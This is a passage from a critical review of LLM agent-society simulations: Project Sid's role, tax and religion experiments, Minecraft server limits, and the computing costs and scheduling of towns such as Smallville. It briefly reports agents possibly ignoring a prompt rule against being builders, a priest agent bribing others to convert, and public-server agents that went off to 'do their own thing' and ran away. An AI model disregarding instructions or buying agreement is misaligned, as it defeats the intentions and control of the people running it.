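The variety of roles is a harder case. The prompt has no instruction to do something different from the neighbors, but it includes what they are doing, right after the request for a subgoal that serves the village, and GPT-4o was trained on many texts in which efficient villages divide their labor. The starting memories are also close to a list of jobs, since they mention places to farm, keep animals and mine. The team also ran villages with the goal of a military or an artistic society, and found scouts and strategists only in the first and curators and collectors only in the second. Only the goal sentence differed between these villages, so the difference in roles came almost directly from it.

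The job titles also depend on the judge. The prompt contains the line "Do NOT choose to be a builder," presumably because Sid's agents were bad at building, yet builders appear in the team's analysis of what each profession did. Either some agents ignored the instruction or the judge called them builders for doing something else. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that several titles can fit the same goals, and that the engineer in their example, who works on semi-automated farming, could equally be called a farmer.

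This affects the main measure, role entropy, which is zero if every agent has the same job and highest if the agents are spread evenly over many. In an invented example, 30 agents spread evenly over six jobs have an entropy of 2.58 bits. If the judge labels the five engineers as farmers, the entropy drops to 2.25 bits, though no agent has changed its behavior.

The remaining evidence is the ablation. Without the social awareness module, agents could not form profiles of one another, and their roles became very similar and changed over time. So thirty agents with the same character, model and goal took up different work only when they had information about what the others were doing. The prompt does not dictate this, and it is a real but modest finding about how GPT-4o agents coordinate.

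The ablation also counts somewhat against the reading of persistence given above. If the instruction to keep the same subgoal were enough, agents without the module should have kept their subgoals too. Perhaps they chose small tasks, like gathering wood, and finished them quickly. Or perhaps removing the module changed the goal prompt in other ways, since the team printed only one version of it. A sharper test would leave the module in place but show each agent summaries from a different village, so that agents received the same amount of text but could not use it to coordinate. A second test would delete the sentence about keeping the subgoal. If roles were still varied and stable after both changes, that would be much better evidence of emergence.

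The team's other evidence is the agents' actions. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the soil, guards crafted fences, and most actions were largely exclusive to one role. An agent's social goals feed into its intentions, which feed into its actions, so this mostly shows that agents carried out their own goals. That is a good sign for PIANO, which was meant to keep agents consistent, but it does not independently confirm that professions had emerged.

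### Outcomes that hide outside the goal

Without any computing, a researcher can ask what an obedient reader would do with the prompt's instructions if there were no society around it, and treat any matching result as built in until an experiment shows otherwise. This check would be useful well beyond Sid, because *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 studies, found prompts that fix the outcome in about half of them. Some researchers take precautions, as in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which gave agents on a grid with scarce energy the rules and the possible actions but no goal of staying alive. The agents behaved much the same when the researchers replaced "attack and kill" in the prompt with "attack and eliminate" or plain "attack".

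Later agents have divided up work without a prompt like Altera's. Faldor and colleagues gave their four agents a single paragraph about the game that left the players to decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labor in the chat, and within a minute another answered with a different plan. The agents soon settled into roles such as scouting for food and preparing a portal. Because the negotiation is in the chat log, no judge has to infer the roles from repeated goals, but one run with four agents isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

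A society that grows from a one-line goal is not necessarily emergent, because other parts of the setup can shape it. In Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol spent three hours in Minecraft with the instruction "Build a thriving civilization." They set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits, and an agent called Ada became their leader. Ada was also the first name in the directory they used to find each other, and Y Combinator reports that the hierarchy followed the directory's order. Shuffling the directory between runs would show whether the first agent listed always becomes the leader.

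### Taxes and a frozen constitution

In the tax experiment, a written constitution requires the agents to put 20 percent of their inventory into a community chest. Twenty-five constituents pay the tax and vote, while three influencers campaign either for or against taxes. Another agent, the election manager, stays in a remote spot and does the administrative work. Each run lasts 20 minutes.

1. During the first ten minutes there are five tax seasons, two minutes apart. In each, agents receive a signal and have 20 seconds to pay.
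2. At minute 5, the constituents and influencers comment on the constitution, and a minute later the election manager turns the comments into amendments.
3. At minute 7 the constituents vote, and by minute 8 the manager has counted the votes and revised the text.
4. At minute 10 every agent receives the new constitution, and five more tax seasons follow.

Before the constitution was amended, constituents paid about 20 percent in taxes, whether the influencers favored or opposed taxes. In a run with anti-tax influencers, the amendment lowered the tax rate to 5–10 percent, and payments fell from 20 percent to 9 percent. Over four runs per condition, payments fell after the vote when the influencers opposed taxes and rose when they favored them.

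The prompts again explain much of the result. The prompt for Thorin, an anti-tax influencer, includes the belief that 20 percent is "incredibly high" and that the rate should be around 5–10 percent, the same rate the village adopted. Lira, who is pro-tax, believes the rate should be at least 25 percent and that not paying is extremely selfish. The prompts therefore already contained both the direction and the size of the reform. The agents were also likely to comply, because they could see the constitution and received a signal when taxes were due. Yang told Mitchell that obeying a law is part of the common sense that comes with the language model.

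None of this guaranteed that every step would work. The influencers had to reach enough constituents and change their opinions, the manager had to write those opinions into an amendment that could pass, and the constituents had to act on the new text. Someone who read the prompts could predict the result but would not know which step was responsible for it.

The frozen-constitution control separates two ways an anti-tax campaign could lower payments. Constituents might hear Thorin's arguments and pay less, or they might vote for a lower rate and then obey it. In the control runs, the influencers campaigned and the agents gave feedback as before, but the constitution stayed the same, and so did payments. The change in payments in the other runs therefore came through the law. Campaigning alone had no visible effect on what agents put in the chest, though it strongly affected their stated opinions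 and votes.

| Condition | Payments with anti-tax influencers | Payments with pro-tax influencers |
|---|---|---|
| Full agents, constitution can change | fell | rose |
| Full agents, constitution frozen | unchanged | unchanged |
| Agents with modules removed, constitution can change | rose | rose |

This experiment is better designed than the job experiment. Its control changes only what the claim is about, whereas removing the social awareness module takes away a whole part of the agent and an unknown amount of prompt text. Having influencers push in both directions rules out a downward drift in payments over time regardless of the law. The outcome is the share of an agent's inventory that it deposits, which the game can count, so no LLM judge has to decide what counts as a tax. The intervals cover only four runs per condition, but they do treat each run as the unit of analysis.

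The row with modules removed is harder to interpret. Ahn and colleagues take it to show that the removed modules are necessary for influence to spread. In one place they write that these agents lacked the social, goal and grounding modules, and in another that the baseline agent keeps only memory, skill execution and the controller. The second description would leave the agents without a talking module, and the result would be trivial because agents that can't talk can't be persuaded. Oddly, payments also rose even with anti-tax influencers present. GPT-4o may tend to favor higher taxes when nobody argues against them. The team did not run a condition without influencers, which would have shown how the constituents vote when left alone.

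The experiment supports the fairly narrow claim that GPT-4o agents in this village adjusted their payments to the text of a rule and ignored lobbying that had not become a rule. It is much weaker evidence about people. Altera left out guards and police because enforcement would have been too complex to build, so an agent that kept its planks risked nothing. An agent that paid also gave up little, because a builder who starts with 10 birch planks and 30 stone has little use for them in a world that ends after 20 minutes. Human taxpayers want to keep their money and worry about getting caught, and a simulation of why they pay would need to include both.

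## Project Sid at 500 agents: a religion spreads and the server reaches its limit

The tax village had 29 agents. For the last experiment in *Project Sid*, Altera put 500 agents with the PIANO architecture into one Minecraft world and let it run for 9,000 seconds, or about seven and a half game days. The map measured 1,000 by 1,200 blocks and had six towns, each only a circle with a radius of 50 blocks in which 33 agents started. The other 302 agents started at random points in the countryside, at about one-sixteenth the density of the towns. A language model wrote a name and personality for almost every agent, such as Nona, who procrastinates and avoids work. All the agents knew the names and locations of the six towns.

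Twenty of the agents in a town called Meadowbrook were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The description of one priest, Norman, includes the sentence "You cannot help but continue to invite others" and gives him a talent for turning other people's interests into reasons to join his church. Altera had written both the religion and the preaching into the priests' prompts, so the experiment could only show how the other 480 agents would respond. TechRadar's *AI characters find religion in Minecraft* nevertheless reported that at this scale the characters "suddenly found religion".

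The run was also smaller than some accounts suggest. Yang presented the project to neuroscientists as a simulation of 1,000 agents, according to Mitchell, and a photo caption in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes a thousand agents living on their own for days. The team ran worlds with more than 1,000 agents, but these overloaded the Minecraft server, and agents sporadically stopped responding. All the published results on religion and culture come from a single run with 500 agents that lasted two and a half hours.

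### Why a live game server limits population

A Minecraft server updates its world 20 times a second, so it has 50 milliseconds for each update, called a tick, to compute player movements, block changes and animal behavior. *Meterstick* (Eickhoff, Donkervliet and Iosup, 2021) explains that a server that finishes early waits for the next tick, while one that finishes late falls behind and the game starts to stutter. If the server only had to compute agents, 500 of them would get a tenth of a millisecond each per tick, and 1,000 would get half that. But it also has to simulate growing plants, falling blocks and player-built machines, and Eickhoff and colleagues found that response times on a cloud server could become too slow to play with just one player connected.

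Adding processors does not help much because the server runs in a single thread on one core, according to *EvoCraft* (2020). Spreading the work over several cores is hard when one change triggers the next. In an example from Eickhoff and colleagues, a player removes the keystone of a bridge. Each block falls only after its neighbor has gone, so the program has to process the blocks in order.

Commercial operators get around this by running many copies of the world. Hypixel, the most populated Minecraft server at the time, had 216,762 players online, but they were spread over thousands of separate worlds, and players in different worlds could not meet. A researcher who did the same would have many small societies instead of one large one, which would be an improvement for most claims about societies because each copy is a separate run. Splitting one world into zones on different servers works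 for games with a fixed landscape. But Ron, Donkervliet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Servo* that Minecraft's landscape keeps changing, so the servers would have to coordinate constantly along every border. In their tests, the ordinary Minecraft server held up to 90 players, and their own design, which moves some of the work to cloud services, held 150. Eickhoff and colleagues put the ceiling at 200 to 300 under very favorable conditions. Altera exceeded that, perhaps because its agents stood still more often than human players do.

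The language model imposes a separate limit because a live game keeps running while the model generates a reply. If a reply takes three seconds, the game advances 60 ticks in that time. In the job experiment, each agent set itself a new social goal every 5 to 10 seconds, so 500 agents would need 50 to 100 replies per second for this module alone, and PIANO has about ten modules. Newer platforms have the same problem. In *EMIP*, Terao, Sagara and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft environment whose clock researchers can speed up, but this only helps while the agents' models can reply fast enough.

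Smallville did not have this problem because the town's clock advanced only after the model had responded. In a live game, overload can change the result as well as delay it. An agent that ignores a priest because the server is overloaded looks the same as one that has no interest in religion, so Altera was right not to analyze its larger runs.

### MineLand: more agents on a desktop PC

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MineLand*, asked how many agents an ordinary desktop computer could run. Earlier research platforms started a complete copy of the game program for every agent. MineLand uses a single thread per agent instead, which accounts for most of its capacity. The computer could run 32 agents that received first-person video, or 128 that did not. Chat messages reach only agents within a certain distance, which reduces the work of delivering them.

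Yu and colleagues limited sight and hearing mainly for realism, so that agents would have to ask one another for information. But the agents were less capable without vision. In one test, an agent on a mountaintop had 100 seconds to find the ocean. It succeeded in four of five attempts with video and in two of five without. Altera's agents had no vision.

The capacity figures show that the platform works with that many agents, but the social experiments add little further evidence. In one, nine agents were instructed to pick the shorter of two towers before a tenth chose. The tenth copied them if its personality description made it a conformist, and correctly chose the taller one if the description made it independent. In another, 48 agents planned a treasure hunt. All 48 intended to cooperate when described as outgoing and agreeable, compared with 24 when described as the opposite. Yu and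 colleagues counted intentions in the agents' written plans, not anything the agents did together, so the test is closer to 48 separate interviews than to a simulated society.

### What counts as a convert

Altera measured the spread of Pastafarianism by searching the agents' chat for keywords. An agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" counted as an indirect convert. Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct, but never back. The number of converts rose steadily and had not leveled off after two hours.

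Given this definition, the total could not have fallen. In an invented example, a priest visits a village of five agents, none of whom ever believes a word of it:

| Minute | What happens | New status | Total converts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ben tells the priest that he doesn't believe in the Spaghetti Monster | Ben: direct | 1 |
| 12 | Cara says she would like spaghetti for dinner | Cara: indirect | 2 |
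| 20 | Dov warns Eve that the Pastafarian is coming back | Dov: direct | 3 |
| 31 | Eve complains that all this talk of pasta is holding up the mine | Eve: indirect | 4 |
| 60 | Nobody has mentioned the subject for half an hour | no change | 4 |

By the end, 80 percent of the village has converted, and a chart of the total would show a young religion doing well.

The steady rise is not evidence of persuasion either. Suppose that each of the 480 agents who are not priests has a one-in-a-thousand chance per minute of using a keyword for any reason, and that the priests influence nobody. After *t* minutes, the expected number of converts is

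480 × (1 − 0.999^t)

which gives 35 after 75 minutes and 67 after 150. On a chart this is almost a straight line with no sign of leveling off. The rate is made up, and the real one may be much lower, since Minecraft has no pasta and agents have little reason to bring it up. Altera could have measured it by running the same world without priests.

Altera's case is also stronger because the game has no pasta, so most of the talk about spaghetti probably did start with the priests. The words turned up in other towns as priests and converts traveled, and the team recorded when each agent first heard a keyword and from whom. A distinctive vocabulary therefore seems to have spread from 20 agents to others through conversation. This is evidence of exposure and repetition, like the spread of news about Isabella's party in Smallville, though Park and colleagues asked their agents directly what they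 knew and checked the answers.

Calling it religion requires more evidence, and construct validity is the weak point. The keyword search cannot distinguish believers from agents who are joking, refusing or being polite, and GPT-4o agents are very polite. It would also miss motives, since an agent that praises the Spaghetti Monster in exchange for an emerald counts the same as one that does so for nothing. Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* describes a video from Altera in which the most active trader was a priest who was bribing townsfolk to convert.

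The map of the religion's spread has the same flaw as the chart. Altera drew a circle around each convert, extending as far as its voice carried, and measured the total area the circles covered. Because converts could not lose that status, an agent that mentioned pasta once and then crossed the map in silence would still have counted as extending the religion's reach wherever it went.

Project Sid could have used better measures without much difficulty. It could have counted only agents that had used a keyword in the last ten minutes, so that the number could fall. It could have asked agents at the end whether they belonged to the church, or checked whether they gave up anything for it, such as time or items. It could also have compared agents that had heard a priest with agents that had not. Replacing Pastafarianism with an invented creed would have helped too, because GPT-4o knew about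 the Flying Spaghetti Monster from its training, so agents needed little persuading to join in the joke.

### Memes by keyword

Altera also studied memes, meaning ideas that the agents came up with themselves. The count for a meme could fall as well as rise, because the team checked whether an agent had mentioned it in the past two minutes. The problem is how the team decided what counted as a meme.

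*Project Sid* says in one place that its memes came from the agents' conversations and in another that they came from the agents' goals. According to the published prompt, a language model summarized each agent's intentions and was told to include keywords for "common ideas, themes, memes, group names, etc." This produced a list of 13 topics, and the team then searched for keywords such as "eco", "dance" and "meditation". The list includes dance parties, pranks and vintage fashion, but also "Crafting and Resource Gathering", which is ordinary Minecraft play. The last entry, "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", is a malfunction in which agents fixate on oak logs. Altera had planted the first two entries, the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings.

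Keywords can mislead here, as they can with converts. Suppose three agents have the goals "decorate the town hall", "collect a second stack of logs" and "replant the trees we felled". A search for the letters "eco" would match "decorate" and "second" but miss the third agent, the only one interested in the environment. Searching for whole words would avoid the false matches but still miss that agent.

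The team reports that agents in towns produced more memes per head than agents in the countryside, and concludes that memes need a threshold population density. A comparison between two densities cannot show a threshold. Rural agents had fewer neighbors to talk to, so they may have mentioned fewer memes only because they talked less. Counting memes per conversation would show whether that explains the difference.

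The towns also developed different interests. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed ecology, while those in Clearwater liked pranks. Altera takes this as a sign that each town developed its own culture, but there are simpler explanations. Woodhaven was in a forest, and its agents' memories described it that way. Each town also had 33 randomly generated personalities, so two or three talkative environmentalists could have started the discussions. If Woodhaven's agents focused on ecology in all of ten runs, the forest would be the likely cause. If a different town did so each time, that would point to chance or conversation, and swapping the residents' personalities between towns would help distinguish the two. A single run cannot settle the question, because Altera says in a video described by Slashdot that its worlds turned out differently every time.

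### Polite loops and the move to spreadsheets

*Project Sid* acknowledges several limits. The agents had no vision and little spatial reasoning, so they were bad at finding their way and building things together. They also lacked strong drives of their own, such as survival, curiosity or a need for community, which the team thinks a society needs in order to develop. Because the underlying models learned from human writing, the agents cannot show how democracy, money or communication systems would arise from nothing. The same limit applies to religion, though the paper doesn't list it.

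Yang told BBC Science Focus that the company also had to "introduce things into the society" to make sure it wouldn't collapse. Groups of agents had fallen into endless loops of polite agreement, or kept chasing goals they could not reach. In its earlier post, Altera said a memory feature that condenses recent events reduced the loops in which agents repeated the same action. It also described a test in which a queen gave orders to managers, who passed them on to workers, and one agent's failure to communicate sent the whole group further and further from its goal.

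These repairs are reasonable engineering, but they make it harder to claim that the society sustained itself. If a designer adds a rule that breaks up repetitive conversations, that rule is partly responsible for the variety of topics that follows. Readers would need to know what the company added, when, and whether it was active in the 500-agent run. It would be even better to test the society with each repair removed in turn. If the world collapsed without one of them, that would be an interesting result about GPT-4o agents.

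No such study seems likely to come from the company. When it let the public onto its servers, players found the agents too independent, although the team had described them as lacking strong drives. Yang recalls that an agent would say it wanted to do its own thing, then run away. The company then turned to agents that operate office software and scored about 50 percent on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which most systems at the time scored 20 to 25 percent. *The Excel AI Revolution Has Started* (Christie, 2026) reports that spreadsheets stood out among the tasks. Christie, a co-founder who also worked on Project Sid, created the resulting product, an Excel agent called Shortcut. PYMNTS's *Is ‘Shortcut’ the New Excel?* reports that the company raised $33 million in 2025 and that Shortcut ran on Anthropic's model Claude.

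Yang still hopes to build digital humans, but he told BBC Science Focus that making agents similar to people "could be counterproductive", because customers want assistants that do as they are told.

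## AI Metropolis: the computing cost of a simulated town

The capacity of a live Minecraft server limited Project Sid's population. By contrast, Smallville's simulated clock pauses until the language model responds, so a town like it can grow as long as someone will pay for the model calls and wait for them to finish. *AI Metropolis* is an engine that reorders a simulated town's model calls so that the simulation finishes sooner. To measure the workload, Xie and colleagues recorded every call that the original Smallville code made to GPT-3.5 over 40 simulated days.

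### The price of an agent-day

On an average day, the 25 agents made 56,700 calls to the language model. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies charge by the token. The average call had a prompt of 643 tokens and a reply of 22. The replies are short, presumably because many are only a rating or a yes or no.

Each agent therefore makes 2,268 calls a day, which take about 1.46 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, gives the price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, as $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. One agent-day on Luna then costs

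1.457 × $0.10 + 0.0497 × $0.50 ≈ $0.17

The much stronger GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much on OpenAI's price list. The table multiplies these figures by the number of agents.

| Agents | Calls per day | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost on Luna | Cost on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,268 | 1.46 million | 50,000 | $0.17 | $17 |
| 25 | 56,700 | 36.4 million | 1.24 million | $4.26 | $426 |
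| 500 | 1.13 million | 729 million | 24.8 million | $85 | $8,529 |
| 10,000 | 22.7 million | 14.6 billion | 497 million | $1,706 | $170,600 |

For $85, a researcher can simulate 500 agents for a day once or 25 agents for a day twenty times. For most claims about whole societies, the twenty small runs are a better use of the money because the large run provides only one observation.

Dollar figures like these go out of date quickly. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), Luna's predecessor cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when OpenAI announced it in late June 2026, which would have put a day in Smallville at about $44. A month later, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reported a cut to $0.20 and $1.20, which would have lowered that to about $9. By late September, the same day cost $4.26. Token counts are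 a better basis for comparison, but they also depend on the model. Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, which counts as output. If the average reply took 200 tokens instead of 22, the cost of an agent-day on Luna would more than double, to $0.37.

OpenAI also takes 30 to 40 percent off the price of requests that can wait two or eight hours. A simulated town can hardly use this discount, because an agent's next call usually depends on the answer to its last one. If all 2,268 of an agent's calls for one simulated day had to run one after another and each took the full two hours, simulating that day would take 189 days.

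The number of tokens an agent uses also depends on its design. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) compared several systems for simulating the residents of a city. Its version of the Smallville agent used about 70,000 tokens a day, less than a twentieth of what Xie and colleagues recorded, most likely because the agents in the city call the model much less often. Five other designs used between 14,000 and 22,000.

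### Why a crowded town may cost more

The table is based on the assumption that agents in a big town behave like those in Smallville, which is reasonable if the map grows with the population. If 500 agents share the original map, though, each has about twenty times as many others to run into. More encounters mean more memories to rate, more changes of plan and more conversations, all of which take model calls.

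The recorded days show how much conversations add to the number of calls. The town made about 5,000 calls between noon and 1 p.m., when agents hold long conversations, compared with 800 between 6 and 7 a.m., when they are just getting up. If crowding made all sixteen waking hours as busy as noon, a day would take 80,000 calls, 41 percent more than the average. A more crowded town could exceed the noon rate of a town of 25, although an agent can only hold so many conversations at once.

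There is little direct evidence on how computing costs grow with population. *CityReal* reports that they rise roughly in proportion, but its 3,000 agents are spread over the Tokyo metropolitan area, so they should seldom meet by chance. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) describes a simulated fire with one to five agents, in which token use rose steeply with each added agent and became harder to predict. With three or more agents, it spiked, probably when several had to make new plans at once. Token use would have risen with more agents anyway, and five are too few to show how it scales. But an estimate based on the average day would be too low for an event like a fire that everyone notices.

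### Waiting for the slowest agent

Each step in Smallville covers ten seconds of game time, so a day has 8,640 steps, and the whole town makes only six or seven calls per step. The original program worked through the agents one at a time. Xie and colleagues compared their engine with a stronger baseline, in which all agents send their calls for a step at once and wait for the last call to finish.

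With 25 agents, up to 25 calls could run at once in this baseline, but the average was 1.94. In most steps a few agents make nearly all the calls, because an agent in conversation needs a series of calls that each depend on the one before, while a sleeping agent needs none. GPUs, the chips that run the models, are far more efficient when they process many requests together, so running about two at a time wastes hardware, and adding more GPUs barely helps.

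Most of the waiting is unnecessary. If Isabella is serving coffee and Klaus is reading in the library, neither can see the other, so Klaus's next step does not depend on Isabella's last one. In the recorded days, an agent depended on an average of 1.85 agents from the previous step, including itself. Making it wait for all 25 agents creates what Xie and colleagues call false dependencies, and the number of false dependencies grows with the population.

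### Letting distant agents run ahead

The remedy comes from processor design. When an instruction is waiting for slow data, a modern processor carries on with later instructions that don't need that data. Engineers call this out-of-order execution. AI Metropolis does the same with agents, so Klaus can be at 2:10 p.m. while Isabella is still at 2:05, as long as neither could have noticed the other in between. Agent A has to wait for agent B if

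distance between A and B ≤ (step A − step B + 1) × maximum speed + perception radius

In Smallville, an agent moves at most one cell per step and sees up to four cells away. Suppose Klaus is about to start step 110 while Isabella is still on step 100. The right-hand side is (110 − 100 + 1) × 1 + 4 = 15. If they are 14 cells apart, Klaus has to wait, because Isabella could walk ten cells toward him while catching up and he could take one toward her, leaving them three cells apart and within sight of each other. If they are 16 cells apart, they would still be at least five cells apart after those moves, so he can go ahead.

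The rule therefore limits how far ahead Klaus can get at each distance:

| Distance to Isabella | Klaus has to wait once he is ahead by | In game time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cells | 1 step | 10 seconds |
| 15 cells | 10 steps | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 30 cells | 25 steps | about 4 minutes |
| 100 cells | 95 steps | about 16 minutes |
| 172 cells (opposite corners of the map) | 168 steps | 28 minutes |

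Isabella never has to wait for Klaus, because an agent that is behind in simulated time cannot affect steps that an agent ahead of it has already run. The rule is conservative, so Klaus waits even if Isabella stays at her counter the whole time, but the engine never has to undo a step.

The maximum speed applies to information as well as to agents. If agents could phone each other, or if the mayor could address the whole town at once, news would travel faster than anyone can walk, and any agent might depend on any other. The limited sight and hearing that make a game world realistic also make it quicker to simulate. AI Metropolis would do little to speed up a simulated group chat, where every agent can read every message.

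Agents on the same step and within five cells of each other form a cluster and advance together, because their actions can conflict. Two of them might head for the same bathroom, for example, and the program has to settle that before the cluster moves on. If A is close to B and B is close to C, all three are in the same cluster, so a packed café is one large cluster. At Isabella's party, the engine would again have to wait for the slowest guest at every step, so crowding can slow the simulation as well as increase token use.

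When there are more calls than the GPUs can take, the engine first serves the agents at the earliest step, since they hold up the most others. This priority scheduling cut the time to simulate a noon hour with 500 agents on eight GPUs from 7,114 seconds to 6,148, or about an hour and 42 minutes, which is still too slow for a live game.

### What the speedups measure

AI Metropolis ran between 1.3 and 4.15 times as fast as a baseline in which all agents wait for each other at every step. The speedup depends on how many model calls are available to keep the GPUs busy. In the noon hour, on eight GPUs running the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the speedup was 1.88 times with 25 agents, 4.15 times with 500, and 3.94 times with 1,000. At 1,000 agents, even the baseline has enough calls to keep the GPUs fairly busy, so there is less idle time to remove. On a single GPU, the speedup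 peaked at 1.87 times with 100 agents. With the 70-billion-parameter version, on larger GPUs, it never went much above two times.

Xie and colleagues also computed an ideal schedule from the complete record of who met whom, which no real engine could have in advance. AI Metropolis reached about 75 percent of the ideal speed for a full day with 25 agents on eight GPUs, and 97 percent for the noon hour with 1,000 agents, so a better waiting rule would add little speed in a large town.

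The researchers built the 1,000-agent town by joining copies of Smallville into one large map. The agents in each copy replayed a different recorded day, with the same movements, the same prompts and replies of the same length as in the recording. No agent met anyone from another copy. The researchers kept density constant, so the test cannot show whether crowding increases the computation each agent needs. It also provides no evidence about friendships or the spread of news among 1,000 agents.

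Replay is a sensible way to measure speed. Rajib, Zheng and Lou (2026) point out in *AgentServeSim* that replaying calls at their original times would fix the schedule that a new system is supposed to change. Xie and colleagues instead fixed the content of each call and let each scheduler decide when to make it, so every scheduler had exactly the same work to do.

### Memory on the GPU

Systems from 2026 deal with a different bottleneck, GPU memory. To avoid processing an agent's whole prompt again on every call, a server can cache the model's intermediate calculations for it on the GPU. Some simulations also give every agent its own small add-on to the model. With hundreds of agents, these caches and add-ons no longer fit, and the server spends time moving them in and out.

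Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleSim*, start from the fact that only a small share of agents need the model at any moment, about 20 percent in their main tests. Ordinary servers make room by removing the data that they have gone longest without using. That is a poor guide in a simulation, where an agent that has been walking quietly for ten minutes may be about to arrive and need the model again. ScaleSim instead estimates how soon each agent will need it:

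time to next call = the smaller of (time left in the current action) and (distance to another agent ÷ speed)

In an invented example, Isabella has 40 steps of cleaning left, and Klaus is walking toward her from 12 cells away. The estimate for her is 12 steps, the time Klaus needs to reach her, so the server keeps her data on the GPU and removes the data of an agent who will sleep for another 2,000 steps. If the server had already removed Isabella's data, it would reload it before Klaus arrived. The estimates only need to put the agents in roughly the right order.

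ScaleSim was up to 1.74 times as fast as a standard server in a simulation of information passing through a social network, but only up to 1.31 times as fast when agents could meet and start conversations, as they do in Smallville. These unplanned meetings are harder to predict. Pan and colleagues criticize AI Metropolis for assuming that what happens while an agent carries out an action has no effect on the model's later replies, which is false in many simulations. The waiting rule takes encounters into account, so the assumption probably matters most in worlds where something can affect an agent from far away.

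*TokenDance* (Bian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes use of the overlap between agents' prompts. In a round with eight Smallville-style agents, any two shared 91 to 97 percent of their cached data. TokenDance keeps one full copy and stores only the differences for the others, which let the same GPU serve up to 2.7 times as many agents at once. It relies on a program that collects every agent's output and sends all of it to everyone, as in a group chat. In a town where agents perceive only their neighbors, prompts should overlap less, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

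### Shortcuts that change the experiment

Scheduling and memory systems have almost no effect on the agents' decisions, though TokenDance makes small approximations when it reuses calculations. These systems save money for researchers who run models on their own or rented GPUs. Researchers who pay a company by the token save nothing, and can only cut their costs by making fewer, shorter or cheaper calls, any of which can change the simulation's results.

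The simplest way to reduce computation is to use a smaller model. Xie and colleagues chose the small Llama 3 partly because it ranked above GPT-3.5 in community comparisons, but a model that is better at chatting will not necessarily produce the same society. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested a change of model on EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models decide how much each household works and spends. In the original study, wages rose faster when unemployment was low, a pattern called a Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.62. Itkin collected decisions from models by the Chinese company DeepSeek, fitted simple formulas to them, and ran the economy on the formulas. The correlation was −0.43 when the model answered directly and −0.73 when it reasoned first. Related models with similar reasoning prompts gave −0.78 and −0.84. Turning off reasoning eliminates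 most of the output tokens, but here it also made the economic pattern much weaker.

Shortening prompts can also change how agents behave. Itkin gave models a list of their peers' opinions and asked them to choose one. GPT-4o always followed a strong majority, but detected a weak one less reliably as the list grew, and Itkin estimates that groups of more than about 900 such agents would fail to reach consensus. This limit disappeared when the prompt also gave the totals for each opinion. A harness that replaces a long list with a count would save tokens, but it would also remove an effect of population size that a researcher might be studying.

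Another shortcut is to leave most agents inactive. Agents that sleep at night because of their own plans need little computation and don't distort the simulation. Waking only a sample of agents, or letting each one call the model only rarely, can distort it. A town of 10,000 agents that each made one call a day would make less than a fifth as many calls as the 25 agents in Smallville, so reports of large simulations should state the number of calls per agent as well as the population. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) describes a system that predicts how a post spreads on the Chinese platform Weibo. It makes about 186 calls per post because it uses the language model only for selected users, whereas AgentSociety, which simulates interactions across the whole population, needs 12,494. Using the model only for selected users may be fine for predicting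 how far a post travels, but it also means that most of the population cannot do anything surprising.

The largest savings come from replacing the model with rules. Bougie and colleagues found language models costly and unreliable for tracking quantities such as an agent's financial pressure, which a program can calculate from income and spending. Other simulations replace the model's decisions themselves. GenWorld, for example, stores the model's choices as probabilities. *APS* (2026) describes training a small classifier on eight million decisions from a simulation of one million agents, then using it to simulate ten million. The classifier generally needs new training data for a different model, prompt or population.

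According to Itkin, whether such replacements work depends mainly on what agents perceive. If all of them react to the same number, such as an inflation rate, a formula for the average agent is accurate, and quadrupling the population halves the error. If they react to what their own community is saying, the error stops shrinking however large the population becomes. Agents that react only to their neighbors and remember a long history are the hardest to replace, and this describes Smallville's agents. Itkin still tried to replace them by fitting one formula for whether an agent passes on Isabella's invitation and another for whether the agent attends. On average the news reached 11.4 of 25 agents and 4.5 attended, close to the original 13 and 5. But Itkin didn't have the town's real network of acquaintances, and the result depends on the assumed one, which gave each agent about six. The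 simplified agents also can't bring a date or suggest a Shakespeare reading, so they can't produce outcomes the researcher hasn't thought of.

That limitation makes simple agents useful for finding outcomes that are built into a simulation. EconAgent had also reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. When Itkin replaced the households with agents that work or not at random, the correlation was −1.00. The simulation calculates output almost directly from the number of agents at work, so the pattern would appear regardless of the language model's output.

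At current prices, researchers can test most shortcuts on a small town before relying on them in a large one. Ten full runs of a Smallville day and ten with the shortcut would cost at most $85 on Luna. If the two sets differ in how far news spreads or how many agents come to a party, the shortcut is affecting the result. If they agree, the shortcut might still fail with 10,000 agents, because Itkin found that the error can grow with the population when agents respond to their neighbors.

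## AgentSociety: ten thousand agents in a simulated city

AgentSociety, a platform that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing released in 2025, uses one of those savings. A language model decides what each resident of a simulated city wants to do, while formulas and map data settle much of the rest. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose using the platform to test policies before anyone spends money on them. They also compare its results with real events, which was not done for Smallville or Project Sid.

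### A city map instead of a game

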